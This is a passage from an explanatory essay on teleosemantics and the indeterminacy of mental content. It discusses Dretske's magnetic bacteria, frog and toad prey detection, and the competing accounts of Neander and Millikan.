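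Dretske's remedy addresses only the distal problem. He saw that giving the bacterium a second way of finding the sediment, such as a light sensor, would not be enough, because the state could then represent "magnetic north or reduced light". So he required that a creature with definite representations be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing, which leaves no fixed list of nearby signals for the state to represent instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies and stops learning. The remedy also seems to deny definite content to any state that an inborn sensory system produces. Even if it worked, it would not settle which effect in the chain a trait was selected for, because a frog that could learn any number of ways of finding insects would still find them in order to eat, and eat in order to survive.

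The biology in Dretske's example is roughly right but too simple. *Migration rate of mud bacteria as a function of magnetic field strength* describes marine and freshwater bacteria that carry a chain of magnetite crystals and swim north when separated from the mud. The magnetic field lines at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, slope steeply into the ground, so swimming north quickly returns the bacteria to the bottom, where they seem to thrive best.

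But these bacteria react to oxygen as well as to the magnetic field. According to *Bacterium found to have strange magnetic personality* (2006), a news report, biologists had long observed that high oxygen levels in the laboratory make them swim towards magnetic north in the Northern Hemisphere and towards magnetic south in the Southern. Some species also need a little oxygen, so their goal is better described as oxygen-poor water than as oxygen-free sediment. The philosophical version of the example therefore wrongly assumes that the bacteria can respond to oxygen levels only through the field. The puzzle remains, because the magnetosomes still determine which way the bacteria swim, and a bar magnet could still send them the wrong way.

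The news report described an exception to the accepted model, in which the magnet helps the cell get down and away from oxygen. A team led by Sheri Simmons, then a graduate student at MIT, had found large numbers of bacteria in a pond near Woods Hole that swim towards magnetic south when oxygen is high. On the steep field lines there, swimming south takes them up. Anyone who says that magnetosomes are for reaching oxygen-poor water is relying on the accepted model. We may not know what the magnet was good for in the southward swimmers, but that would be ignorance rather than the indeterminacy that troubled Dretske.

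### Ninety strikes

The philosopher Manolo Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* (2013), describes the choice between low and high candidates as a trade-off. As an invented example, suppose that some ancestral frogs struck 90 times, 70 at flies and 20 at specks of dirt. Each fly added 10 units of fitness, a speck added nothing, and every strike reduced fitness by 1 unit. The frogs' net gain was 70 × 10 − 90 × 1 = 610, or about 6.8 per strike.

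On the low reading, the state that triggered the frog's strikes meant "small dark moving thing here". It was then true in all 90 strikes, with a mean net gain of 6.8. On the high reading, it meant "food here" and was true in only 70 of the 90 strikes (78%), but the net gain when it was true was 9.

Suppose that five of the 70 flies were diseased and gave the frog nothing, while the other 65 were worth slightly more than 10 each, keeping the average at 10. If the state meant "healthy food here", it was true in 72% of the strikes, with a net gain of about 9.8 when true. Each further condition on the food lowers the share of strikes in which the state was true and raises the net gain when it was, so the theory needs a way to weigh the two, which the frogs' history does not provide.

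Martínez explains the trade-off with four terms from signal detection theory. When the target is present, a detector's turning on is a hit and its staying off is a miss. When the target is absent, turning on is a false alarm and staying off is a correct rejection. To use all four terms, we can add ten occasions when a fly sat still in front of a frog and the frog did nothing, without harm to itself.

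| What happened | Occasions | Net gain each time | If the state means "small dark moving thing" | If the state means "food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frog struck at a moving fly | 70 | 9 | hit | hit |
| The frog struck at a speck | 20 | −1 | hit | false alarm |
| The frog ignored a motionless fly | 10 | 0 | correct rejection | miss |

The low reading turns the frog into a perfect detector whose hits are sometimes worthless. On the high reading it is an imperfect detector, but every hit pays. The average gain over the hundred occasions is the same:

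low: 0.9 × 6.78 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 6.1

high: 0.8 × (0.875 × 9 + 0.125 × 0) + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.1

In the high calculation, food was present on 80 of the 100 occasions, and the frog struck on 70 of those 80, which gives the 0.875. Martínez derives the same equality for an imaginary creature called Democritus, which grabs and eats any round orange thing nearby. Most of these things are peaches, and the mechanism contributes exactly as much to its fitness whether we call it a detector of peaches or of round orange things. Selection depends on this total contribution, which does not determine how to divide it between the detector's reliability and the value of its hits.

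The two calculations agree because they add up the same hundred occasions, and any other way of sorting those occasions would give the same total. The equality alone therefore proves no more than Fodor's matching tallies do, and the same reply applies to it. The frog's case is hard because responding to the look and getting the nutrients both helped to produce the 610 units. The arithmetic is useful because it shows what a theorist gives up by choosing one end of the ordering.

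### What selection would have favoured instead

The 20 wasted strikes suggest a way to choose. Selection would presumably have favoured a frog that could tell specks from flies, since it would have saved 20 units, whereas a frog that struck only at specks would have starved. One might infer that the strike was for food, and that responding to small dark moving things was just the means available.

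Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths named the target-of-selection argument in their criticism of it. Artiga reconstructs it with a pair of counterfactuals. If small dark moving things had been pellets and not flies, the frog's detection system would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a system that responded to red triangles. The system's connection with flies is therefore more robust than its connection with small dark things, in the sense that it would have persisted if flies had not been small and dark. On this argument, robustness determines what selection favoured the system for tracking.

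According to Artiga, the argument was the most common response to the indeterminacy problem, but the philosophers who used it reached different conclusions. Sterelny used it to show that the frog represents a fly. Millikan and Shapiro took it a step further. They reasoned that if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever was, and concluded that the frog represents food. Carolyn Price officially rejects the argument, but Artiga thinks she relies on it to arrive at something like "nutritious fly". These differences suggest that the argument may be flawed, because good reasoning should also determine where to stop.

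### The polar bear's coat

Goode and Griffiths argued in 1995 that this reasoning does not stop at food. Selection would not have favoured catching food if doing so had not improved the frogs' fitness, and it would have favoured catching something else if that had improved their fitness. By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents a "fitness-enhancing thing", and the mechanism was not selected for catching food.

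They give a parallel case in which Sober's test leads to a plainly absurd conclusion. The test correctly shows that selection favoured the polar bear's coat for its warmth and not for its weight. But it can also be used to compare being warm with enhancing fitness. A coat that was warm but did not enhance fitness would not have been selected, while a coat that enhanced fitness without being warm would have been. By the same test, then, selection favoured the coat for enhancing fitness and not for being warm.

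Artiga adds that the same result would hold for every signal in nature. Selection favours a signalling system only if it improves fitness, so the same counterfactuals would be true of every such system. A male hoverfly's signal for a female and a frog's signal for prey would both mean "fitness-enhancing thing here". It would not help a defender much to rule out "fitness-enhancing" on the ground that every selected function contributes to fitness by definition. The argument would then lead to the next candidate down, perhaps "food without poison in it and with no predator nearby", which is no more plausible as a frog's thought.

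It is true but uninformative to say that the bear's coat is for enhancing fitness, and absurd to infer that it is therefore not for warmth. Goode and Griffiths conclude that the target-of-selection argument treats a higher-level explanation as a rival to a lower-level one, when it is a supplement. The coat enhanced the bear's fitness by keeping it warm, so we do not need to choose between the two. They compare the mistake to asking whether a sensor that admits only red balls selects them for being red or for being coloured. In their view, Sober's test applies only to properties that compete at the same level, as warmth and heaviness do. They accept that functions are indeterminate but think this is harmless.

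### Artiga's case against both sides

Artiga agrees that the target-of-selection argument fails but thinks Goode and Griffiths are wrong about why. As he reads them, properties are at different levels when one is a specific form of the other, as scarlet is of red, or when one is a way of realising the other. The lower property then can't occur without the higher one, so half of Sober's test makes no sense. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, as in a hot climate, and it can enhance fitness without being warm. Similarly, something could be a fly, food or a small dark moving thing without being either of the others. Sober's test can at least be stated for these properties, so a difference in levels doesn't explain why it goes wrong.

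Artiga may be asking for too tight a connection. A key opens a door because of its shape, and the shape surely doesn't compete with the key's power to open the door, even though the same shape would open nothing if we changed the lock. Being warm could be related to being fitness-enhancing in the same way for a bear in the Arctic. The idea of levels also fits some descriptions of the frog's strike. On a given occasion, the frog got its food by catching a small dark moving thing, so the two descriptions need not compete as accounts of what the strike did.

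But Artiga is right about the properties of the prey, which are what matter for the content of the frog's state. A fly's small, dark, moving appearance does not make it nutritious. The appearance and the nutrients are separate properties that played separate roles, and a theory that assigns the state one definite content still has to choose between them or combine them.

His own objection to the target-of-selection argument is that it lets too much change. In Sober's test, we change the ball, leave the toy alone and check whether the result is the same. The target-of-selection argument changes both the prey and the frog, by imagining flies that look like red triangles and frogs whose eyes detect red triangles. That tells us what might have evolved in place of the actual frog, but not what caused the actual result. It is like asking how to rebuild the toy so that the yellow balls reached the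 bottom.

This shows only that we cannot use Sober to support the argument. Someone might defend it on other grounds, but Artiga thinks this is unlikely to succeed because the argument makes what the frog represents depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose that flies nourish frogs because they carry certain proteins, which he calls proteins X. To decide whether the frog represents flies or proteins X, we have to ask what would have happened if flies had not carried these proteins. Frogs might have turned to other animals that did. But those animals might have been poisonous, too fast or too big, or rebuilding the frog's hunting equipment to catch them might have taken too many resources. In that case it would have been easier for frogs to keep eating flies and adapt to whatever other proteins flies contained.

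If the argument were sound, these possibilities would decide what actual frogs represent. The frog's state would mean "proteins X here" if the other carriers of proteins X had been easy prey, but "fly here" if they had been poisonous, even though the frog's ancestors and their meals were the same in both cases. Artiga finds this incredible, and it is no more credible as an account of what the strike is for, since the toxicity of an animal that no frog ever ate seems to have nothing to do with why the strike spread. He objects that these particular counterfactuals are irrelevant, not that we could never find out what would have happened. He has no general objection to counterfactuals, which Sober's test also uses.

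Frogs starve if their prey loses either its nutrients or its small, dark, moving appearance. A defender therefore cannot single out one of these properties by asking a narrower question, in which the frog stays exactly as it was and the prey loses one property at a time.

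## Answers based on what the mechanism responds to

Karen Neander's answer to the indeterminacy problem starts from the fact that different parts of the frog deal with the prey's appearance and with the nutrients inside it. The nerve cells that trigger the strike never come into contact with the nutrients, and the fly's appearance makes no difference to the gut. In 1995 Neander asked what each part does by itself, and in her later work she asked what each part responds to.

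### Blocked tubes and healthy ovaries

Neander's 1995 paper describes a female mammal that is infertile because of a blockage in her fallopian tubes. Ovaries release eggs and so help bring about pregnancies, and selection favoured them for both effects. This animal's ovaries release eggs but bring about no pregnancies. If failing at any function in the chain counted as malfunctioning, her ovaries would be malfunctioning, along with the rest of her reproductive system. But biologists say that something is wrong with her tubes, not her ovaries.

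Neander concludes that a part malfunctions only if it cannot perform its most specific function, which is what it does on its own. The ovaries can still release eggs, so they are healthy. By the same rule, nothing is wrong with the antelope's haemoglobin when a drought ruins the upland pasture. Neander still counts the later effects as functions, and uses the rule only to decide which function matters when a part performs one and fails at another.

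The relevant part of the frog is its detection mechanism, which enters a certain state when something small, dark and moving goes by. Catching and digesting a fly also depend on the tongue and gut, so the mechanism has done its own job even when it reacts to a lead pellet. Bergman reports that Neander thought it strange to say that the frog misrepresents anything when its detection system is working as designed. She concluded that the state represents something small, dark and moving.

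This argument moves from "no malfunction" to "no misrepresentation", but people often make mistakes when nothing is wrong with their brains. Neander accepts this, and explains that people learn and draw inferences, and that a good inference can still lead to a false conclusion. The frog presumably does neither when it strikes. But this reply assumes that a creature that doesn't infer can misrepresent only by malfunctioning. Someone who thinks the frog's state means "food" will reject that assumption, because they think a pellet can make the state false in a healthy frog. So the argument from malfunction gives Neander a good account of when the detection mechanism is faulty, but it does not establish what the mechanism's state represents.

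### Whether a part has any further functions

Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, argue that Neander should have gone further. A heart circulates blood by pumping, brings nutrients to the cells by circulating blood, and keeps the animal alive by bringing those nutrients. In their view, only pumping is a function of the heart, and the other effects are beneficial consequences. They call pumping "proximal", meaning that the heart does not do it by doing something else. Circulating blood is a function of the whole circulatory system.

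Their first argument is that the parts of an organism are for different things. If keeping the animal alive were a function of the heart, it would be a function of the liver and lungs too, and every organ would have the same function. This is a good reason to deny that a part's functions include the last effects in the chain, which all the parts share. It's a weaker reason to stop after the first effect, because the liver and most other organs don't share later effects such as circulating blood.

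The second argument, which they take from David Buller, is about repairs. Suppose a car's engine stops. If the function of every component were to make the car go, every component would be failing, and we would have no more reason to replace the faulty one than the crankshaft. The third argument is about disease, which many philosophers of medicine define partly in terms of dysfunction. An animal that never meets a mate will not reproduce, but this doesn't mean its heart is diseased. Similarly, male glow-worms in towns often fail to find females because of artificial light. Fagerberg and Garson say the glow-worms' eyes are working properly in the wrong surroundings.

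Neander's rule also ties malfunction to the most specific function, so it gives the same verdicts about the engine, the heart and the glow-worm. The case for the stricter view therefore rests mainly on simplicity. If a part has no functions beyond its most specific one, Fagerberg and Garson see no need for a rule to settle conflicts between functions. The drawback is that many ordinary statements become false. Physiologists say that a motor neuron is for contracting a muscle, but on this view it is only for releasing acetylcholine, the chemical that makes the muscle contract. Fagerberg and Garson treat the usual statement as shorthand for this function and its benefit.

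It can also be hard to say which activity comes first. Fagerberg and Garson sometimes say that the heart's function is to pump and sometimes that it is to beat. A heart drained of blood might go on beating for a while, but it would pump nothing, and a heart seems to pump *by* beating. If so, their definition makes beating the function and pumping only a benefit, although pumping is the standard example of a function.

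Another difficulty is that undamaged parts often do nothing because the conditions they need are missing. An unplugged toaster, for example, cannot heat its coils. Fagerberg and Garson answer that the toaster's function is to heat its coils *when* someone presses the lever and the current is on, so an unplugged toaster that stays cold is doing what it should. But they also say that an animal without food suffers real failures of function, caused by its environment. One could just as well say that the function of its organs is to work when food is available, and that a starving animal's organs are doing what they should. Fagerberg and Garson give no rule for deciding which conditions to include in a function.

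A mechanism whose function is to respond to a trigger can fail in two ways. It can fail to respond when the trigger is present, or it can respond when the trigger is absent. If the trigger for the frog's state is food, then producing that state in response to a pellet is a failure of the second kind. If the trigger is anything small, dark and moving, there has been no failure. The claim that functions are proximal does not determine which trigger is the right one.

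### Functions of responding

Neander took up this question in her book *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* (2018) summarizes her theory as the view that a state represents something if and only if it has the function of being produced in response to that thing. Neander calls these response functions. The theory covers only simple kinds of cognition that do not involve concepts, as Egan points out in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*.

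Some critics object that a function is an effect, whereas whatever triggers a state is a cause. Neander replies that selection can favour a disposition to do one thing in response to another. For example, the iris is for narrowing the pupil in response to bright light, since narrowing it at dusk would be harmful. The light is therefore part of what selection favoured the iris for.

The argument for the low reading is that a detection mechanism cannot have been selected for responding to something it never responded to. Similarly, hearts could not have been selected for pumping blood, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, unless some hearts had pumped blood. The prey's small, dark, moving appearance affected the eyes of ancestral frogs, but its nutrients did not. The mechanism would have reacted the same way to an insect that looked the same but contained no nutrients. So selection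 cannot have favoured the mechanism for responding to nutrients.

This improves on the attempts to choose between the two properties by asking which one caused the strike to spread. Both did, but only the appearance also caused the mechanism to react. The nutrients explain why reacting was worthwhile, so on Neander's theory they are part of why the mechanism has its function, but not part of what it has the function of responding to.

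The argument depends on taking "respond to" to mean "be caused by". Collier proposes instead that a state represents whatever it has the function of occurring together with, whether or not that thing causes it. The frog's state tended to occur when food was nearby, and this helped the frogs that had the state. On Collier's theory, the state therefore represents food as well as something small, dark and moving.

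Millikan argues against functions of this kind, although her target is theories based on information, not Collier's. A general correlation between red things and people's visual states for red depends on everyone's visual system. My visual system can't have the function of making sure that *your* visual system reacts only to red things, so it can't have the function of maintaining the correlation. It can have the function of reacting when something red causes it to. This favours Neander's causal version, though a defender of correlations could reply that each animal's visual system has the function of keeping its own states correlated with things in the world.

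### Worms and anti-worms

Neander's main example is the toad, because biologists know more about how it recognizes prey. Ewert and his coworkers began studying this in the early 1960s. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, compared the behaviour of 20 common toads (*Bufo bufo*) with recordings from single nerve cells in other, paralysed toads.

The experimenters moved black shapes horizontally across a white background at a steady speed. In the behavioural tests they started with a square measuring 2.5 millimetres a side, 70 millimetres from the toad's eye, and then made it 2, 4, 8 or 10 times longer in one dimension. They called a stripe worm-like when its long side lay along the direction of movement, and called the same stripe anti-worm-like when its long side lay across that direction.

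They measured how many times a minute the toad turned to follow the shape, since a toad turns towards prey before it snaps. The toads preferred the worm-like stripes, and the longer an anti-worm-like stripe was, the less often they turned towards it. To compare the two kinds at each length, the experimenters used the formula

D = (W − A) ÷ (W + A)

where W is the average response to the worm-like stripe and A is the average response to the anti-worm-like one. For instance, if toads turned 30 times a minute towards the first and 10 times towards the second, D would be 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that they responded only to the worm-like stripe.

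The experimenters recorded from six classes of cell: three in the retina, one in the pretectal thalamus (a region next to the tectum), and two in the tectum. For each class they calculated how closely the cells' firing rate followed the toads' turning rate as the stripe grew longer.

| Class of cell | Location | Cells recorded | Correlation with turning, anti-worm-like stripes | Correlation with turning, worm-like stripes |
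|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | pretectal thalamus | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5(1) | tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5(2) | tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All six classes did equally well on worm-like stripes, so only the anti-worm-like stripes distinguish them. The T5(2) cells matched the toads' behaviour best, but the margin over the R2 cells is small, and each correlation compares two curves of averages at only five stripe lengths.

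Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes better evidence from later recordings in toads that could move about. When a worm-like stripe entered the area that a T5(2) cell covers, the cell's firing rate rose sharply, and the toad turned towards the stripe just after the peak. When the experimenters showed the toad an anti-worm-like stripe of the same size, the cell fired only once or twice and the toad sat still. Electrically stimulating the layer of the tectum that contains these cells produced prey-catching even when no prey was present.

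The wiring helps explain the preference. T5(1) cells excite T5(2) cells, and TH3 cells inhibit them. T5(1) cells are sensitive to shapes that are long in the direction of movement, and TH3 cells to shapes that are long across it. A worm-like stripe therefore excites the T5(2) cells, and an anti-worm-like one inhibits them.

None of this wiring detects nutrients. According to Neander, a T5(2) cell's activity represents a small elongated object moving along its longest axis. The recordings suggest something close to this, but not a sharp category. Squares produced intermediate activity in these cells, and Ewert and colleagues found no cells that responded exclusively to one shape.

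The biologists sometimes use higher descriptions. Ewert calls the T5(2) cells "prey-detectors", and Collier cites such language to show that neuroethologists, who study the nervous basis of natural behaviour, use high descriptions in their explanations too. But Ewert defines "prey" by shape, as anything with the proportions that make toads respond, and he lists beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes as animals that fit. A strip of card also fits if it moves the right way. On this definition, he can call the cells prey-detectors without implying that they represent food.

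### Which mistakes a toad can make

Collier mentions the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, a natural counterpart of the lead pellet that is distasteful but relatively harmless to toads. It moves like any other worm, so it activates the T5(2) cells and the toad tries to catch it. On Neander's theory, the toad's visual state is correct because a small elongated thing is moving lengthwise. If the state means "prey" and a distasteful worm isn't prey, the state is false.

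Toads can limit such wasted effort. A toad shown the same worm-like dummy repeatedly will eventually stop responding, though it may still respond fully to a dummy with different markings. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that this may stop toads from repeatedly approaching leaves in the wind or objects floating on water. One might take this as a sign that the toad's first response to the leaf was a mistake, but Neander could say that the visual state was correct every time and that the toad stopped acting on it because doing so had brought no reward.

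Brain damage can cause misrepresentation even on the low reading, according to which the pellet causes none. When experimenters destroyed part of a toad's pretectal thalamus, and with it the source of inhibition, a T5(2) cell that had barely reacted to an anti-worm-like stripe fired strongly in response to it. A toad with this damage tries to catch anything that moves. On Neander's theory, its visual state is then often false, because the state's function is to occur in response to worm-like movement and it now occurs without such movement.

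On this theory, a toad can also be wrong when all its parts are working. If an electrode activates the cells, they represent a worm-like thing that isn't there. The state is false because it occurs without the trigger it has the function of responding to, and damage is only one way for that to happen.

Learning complicates this kind of answer. Toads can distinguish worm-like from anti-worm-like stripes soon after they stop being tadpoles, without any experience of catching prey, which fits Neander's picture of an inborn mechanism. But Ewert reports that toads fed by hand become much less selective and will try to catch things that a wild toad would ignore or avoid. Suppose such a toad reacts to the hand that brings its food. If only its evolved response function counts, its visual state is false, even though food is on its way. If learning can give the state a new function, the state may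 be correct, but the hand and the worm have no shape in common, only a past association with food. Neander could reply that the toad has learned to respond to two kinds of shape, and whether that is right depends on how its brain stores what it has learned.

### Light and retinas

On Neander's theory, the toad's state can't represent nutrients because they never affected the eye. This raises the question of why the state represents the worm rather than something nearer. The mechanism could respond to worms only by responding to the light from them and the pattern it made on the retina, so by Neander's reasoning it has the function of responding to these nearer causes too. Her theory therefore seems to allow that the state represents a pattern on the toad's own retina. This is the problem of distal content, which worried Dretske in the case of magnetic bacteria.

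Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, defends Dretske's remedy, which requires that an animal be able to keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing. His example is a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or sound and can learn to recognize their smell as well.

Barry Loewer objects that the learning stops when the animal dies. Garson answers that content depends on functions, and that no mechanism found throughout the species has the function of responding to one rat's final list of signs. The mechanism that all the rats share has the function of responding to whatever signs learning adds. This answers Loewer's objection, but "a sign that learning has added" describes something near the rat rather than a snake. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content, and kept it only for content that explains behaviour.

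Neander's own solution does not require learning, so it can cover an inborn response like the toad's. It compares a nearer candidate with a farther one, and favours the farther one under three conditions:

1. The mechanism has the function of producing the state in response to both candidates.
2. The nearer candidate carries information about the farther one. For Neander, this means that the farther one caused it.
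3. The farther candidate does not carry information about the nearer one.

The pattern on the toad's retina carries information about the worm because the worm caused it, but the worm carries no information about the pattern, which had no effect on the worm. So the toad's state represents the worm. This fits the natural thought that the toad responds to the worm by responding to the retinal pattern.

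Bergman lists Artiga, Price and Schulte among the critics who think this solution fails. Schulte's counterexample, as Garson reports it, concerns an imaginary insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads catch the insect only when it is red, and they evolved to do so because they need potassium. The potassium causes the redness, so the redness carries information about the potassium but not the reverse. By Neander's conditions, the toad's state represents the insect as rich in potassium. But she holds that perceptual states represent visible features, not hidden ones such as what an animal contains, so she has to change the conditions or accept that some low-level perceptual states represent hidden features.

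The example is less far-fetched than it may seem, because the muscles that move a fly are also part of what nourishes the frog. Some of the fly's nutrients therefore help cause the movement that the frog detects. Neander could reply that being muscle and being nutritious are different properties, and that only the first causes the movement. But this reply is harder to give about the imaginary insect, since the potassium that turns it red is what the toads need.

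Schulte's own solution relies on constancy mechanisms, which track a stable feature of an object while the sensory input varies. For example, a tennis ball coming towards you looks roughly the same size all the way, although its image on your retina grows. Toads seem to have a similar mechanism. When experimenters varied the size and distance of a square moving around a free toad, cells in the tectum responded to the square's real size, while cells in the retina responded to the angle it filled. A 5-millimetre square at 70 millimetres fills the same angle as a 10-millimetre square at 140, but the cells in the tectum respond differently to the two. So these cells don't track a particular size of image on the retina.

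The state could still represent a long list of image sizes, each paired with a distance. Schulte therefore adds that a state represents its most natural cause, meaning the one that is least like a list. Garson calls this addition ad hoc and says that Dretske's appeal to learning solves the same problem without it. That criticism seems too harsh, because Millikan's answer to the invented hoverfly rules also assumes that some properties are more natural than others. If Millikan's answer may use that assumption, so may Schulte's, and it gives a reason to say that the toad's state is about a worm-like thing out in the world.

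Redness and potassium are equally natural, so Schulte needs one more condition to get the right answer about the red insect. He says that the toad's state represents the more immediate of the two. Garson objects that distance is irrelevant, since the insect is both red and full of potassium, and the question is which property the toad represents it as having. Garson is right, so Schulte has chosen the low description by stipulation. An argument for that description needs another basis, such as what we want contents to explain.

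### Processing an image or explaining a strike

Neander's argument from explanation is that scientists attribute contents to perceptual states in order to explain how vision works. To explain how a toad's visual system handles a red earthworm, we need to mention the worm's shape and movement. Mentioning prey doesn't help, because the same process would occur whether or not the worm was prey.

The philosopher Carolyn Price thinks that contents should explain behaviour and, according to Collier, that they do so by showing why the behaviour was appropriate. If you see me look at a barometer and pick up an umbrella, you conclude that I think it will rain, because taking an umbrella makes sense if it is going to rain. A belief about the needle's position would not by itself explain why I took the umbrella. Similarly, snapping is appropriate when there is prey in front of the toad, so the state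 that makes the toad snap should represent prey.

Collier relates the two demands to David Marr's account of levels of explanation in vision science. Neander explains the procedure the toad's visual system carries out, and Price explains what the procedure is for. Both explanations can be correct, which gives Collier a reason to keep both contents.

We may not need to attribute the content "prey" to the toad to explain why it snaps. We can say that the toad snapped because its visual system registered a small elongated thing moving lengthwise, and that toads evolved to snap at such things because they were usually food. That explains both the snap and its usefulness without saying that the toad represents food. The umbrella case is different because I connect the barometer with rain in my thinking, whereas the toad may make no connection between the look of a worm and a meal. Price's demand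 is also hard to limit, because snapping at a poisonous worm isn't appropriate either. The toad's state would then have to mean "prey that isn't poisonous", but the toad's eye can't detect poison any more than nutrients.

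## Answers based on what the signal's user needs

Neander looks at what causes the state in the frog's brain, whereas Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanisms that the state guides and asks what has to be true for them to do their job. Striking feeds a frog only if there is food where its tongue lands, so on her account the state means that food is there.

### Producers, signals and users

Millikan's account, first published in 1984, treats an inner state as a signal that passes from a producer to a user, which she calls a consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive for cover, the first beaver produces the signal and the others use it. Within a single frog, the visual system produces the signal and the prey-catching system uses it to aim the tongue.

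As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method, we find a signal's content by working back from its user:

1. Find out what earlier users of the same type did that helped such users to persist or spread. This is the user's function.
2. Consider only the past occasions on which they did it.
3. Explain how they managed it, and ask how the signal had to match the world for them to succeed.
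4. The condition that the signal had to match is its content.

Prey-catching systems spread because they fed frogs. They fed frogs only when the tongue landed on something nourishing, so the frog's state means that there is "frog food" in that place.

Millikan calls the conditions in such an explanation "Normal", with a capital letter because they need not be usual. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, defines a Normal condition as a condition of the same type as those that held when ancestors succeeded and that helped explain their success. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the difference between Normal and usual conditions with a vervet monkey alarm call that makes the monkeys look up for eagles. Suppose that most of these calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. Looking up at a cloud doesn't help a monkey, so the call has helped only when there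 was an eagle. It therefore means "eagle", even if it is usually false.

Success by luck doesn't count either. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief is still false and has not helped in the way such beliefs are supposed to.

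The same method gives an answer about Dretske's magnetic bacteria. The user is whatever moves the cell in the direction the magnetosomes indicate, and it kept the bacteria's ancestors alive by taking them away from oxygen. Millikan says that this user can do its job only if the magnet points towards less oxygen, whether or not it also points to magnetic north. So the signal means "less oxygen this way", and it is false when a bar magnet leads the cell upwards. On this account, the bacteria are the clear case of error in nature that Dretske was looking for.

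Frogs also needed gravity and oxygen to feed, but the state surely doesn't mean "food, in the presence of gravity". Millikan replies that content includes only conditions that vary with the signal according to a rule. The frog's visual system can produce a different state for each place where prey might be, such as on the left or on the right, but gravity is the same for all of these states.

### Whether naming the user helps

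The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an appeal to users only moves the problem. One user of the frog's state is the system that turns the frog towards its prey. We can describe this system's function as turning the frog towards food, or as turning it towards small dark moving things. Any indeterminacy in the user's function then passes to the signal.

Papineau's general formula makes it easy to see how. If a signal causes some behaviour, and the user's function is to achieve some end, then the signal represents the condition that ensures that the behaviour achieves that end. Different ends therefore give different contents:

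| If the user's function is to | The frog's state is correct when there is |
|---|---|
| turn the frog towards small dark moving things | a small dark moving thing |
| put an insect in the frog's mouth | an insect |
| get nutrients into the frog's blood | something the frog can digest |
| help the frog leave offspring | uninfected food, with no predator nearby, and so on |

The encyclopedia adds that Millikan's appeal to Normal conditions is a better answer. We have to mention food to explain why turning helped ancestral frogs on the occasions when it did.

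But a defender of the low reading can point out that the food on those occasions was also small, dark and moving. Most small, dark, moving things where a frog hunts are flies, so a frog that swallows one has probably swallowed a fly. Millikan, who still discusses the example in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024), has replied that this explanation is only statistical. Her theory requires a causal explanation of the user's success, and the frog was nourished because what it swallowed was food.

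Her reply works if the explanation begins when the signal reaches the user. By then the prey's colour no longer matters, because a pale fly in the same place would have fed the frog just as well. The prey's size still matters, because it has to fit in the frog's mouth, but "frog food" can include that. Starting there also excludes the light from the fly and the image on the retina. The frog normally needs both to detect its prey, but if the signal somehow occurred without them while a fly was there, the tongue could still catch the fly.

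A critic can ask why the explanation should begin with the signal, since the full history of the strike includes the prey's appearance as well as its nutrients. According to Bergman, Millikan thinks a signal's job is to guide its user, so its content should be what the user needs to know. That is a reasonable view of signals, but it goes beyond the history. Someone who accepts it can say the frog's state means "food" and still agree with Neander that selection favoured the strike for every useful effect in the chain.

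### Infected flies and infertile females

A successful frog needed more than food. An infected fly could kill it, and so could a crow standing nearby. If the content of the state includes everything that had to go right, it becomes something like "food that is not infected, when no crow is standing nearby", and we could keep adding conditions.

Neander makes the same objection about the male hoverfly, which turns and accelerates to intercept passing females. In a passage that Bergman quotes, she says that a male passed on his genes if and only if he caught a fertile female that lived long enough to lay eggs, and those eggs hatched into fertile offspring. Neander argues that, on Millikan's account, the male's signal is therefore false if the female he is chasing is infertile or about to be eaten by a bat.

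Millikan's rule about conditions that vary with the signal helps a little. A crow threatens the frog whichever way it strikes, so the crow's absence doesn't distinguish the signal for food on the left from the signal for food on the right. But infection is a property of the fly, so "an uninfected fly on the left" and "an uninfected fly on the right" match the frog's states as well as "a fly on the left" and "a fly on the right" do. Fertility is likewise a property of the female hoverfly that the male is tracking.

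Millikan can accept that such detailed contents would make most signals false, so this is not an effective objection. Papineau points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, although that is what they are for. But it is hard to believe that a hoverfly has misperceived a female because a bat eats her the next day, since she could have been exactly the same when he saw her if she had gone on to survive.

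Millikan later added the requirement that a signal's content be something the producer can detect, as well as a condition for the user's success. This seems to solve the problem of the bat, since a hoverfly can't detect what will later happen to a female. According to Bergman, Martínez objects that producers generally can detect these very specific conditions, in the relevant sense of "detect".

The dispute depends on what counts as detecting. If a producer detects only what affects it, the frog can detect neither infection nor nutrients. The requirement would then exclude "food" and leave Millikan with Neander's answer. Millikan defines detection less strictly, because she thinks a state can represent a property that plays no part in causing it. But if a producer detects any condition that is more likely to hold when it signals, the frog also detects uninfected food, since a small dark moving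 thing is more likely to be uninfected food than a random patch of pond is. Millikan needs a meaning of "detect" that covers nourishment but not freedom from infection, and it is hard to see what that could be, since the frog's eye responds to neither.

### Stopping at the catch

Papineau tries to limit the signal's content by limiting the user's function. He borrows Neander's idea of a part's specific function, which is what the part does on its own.

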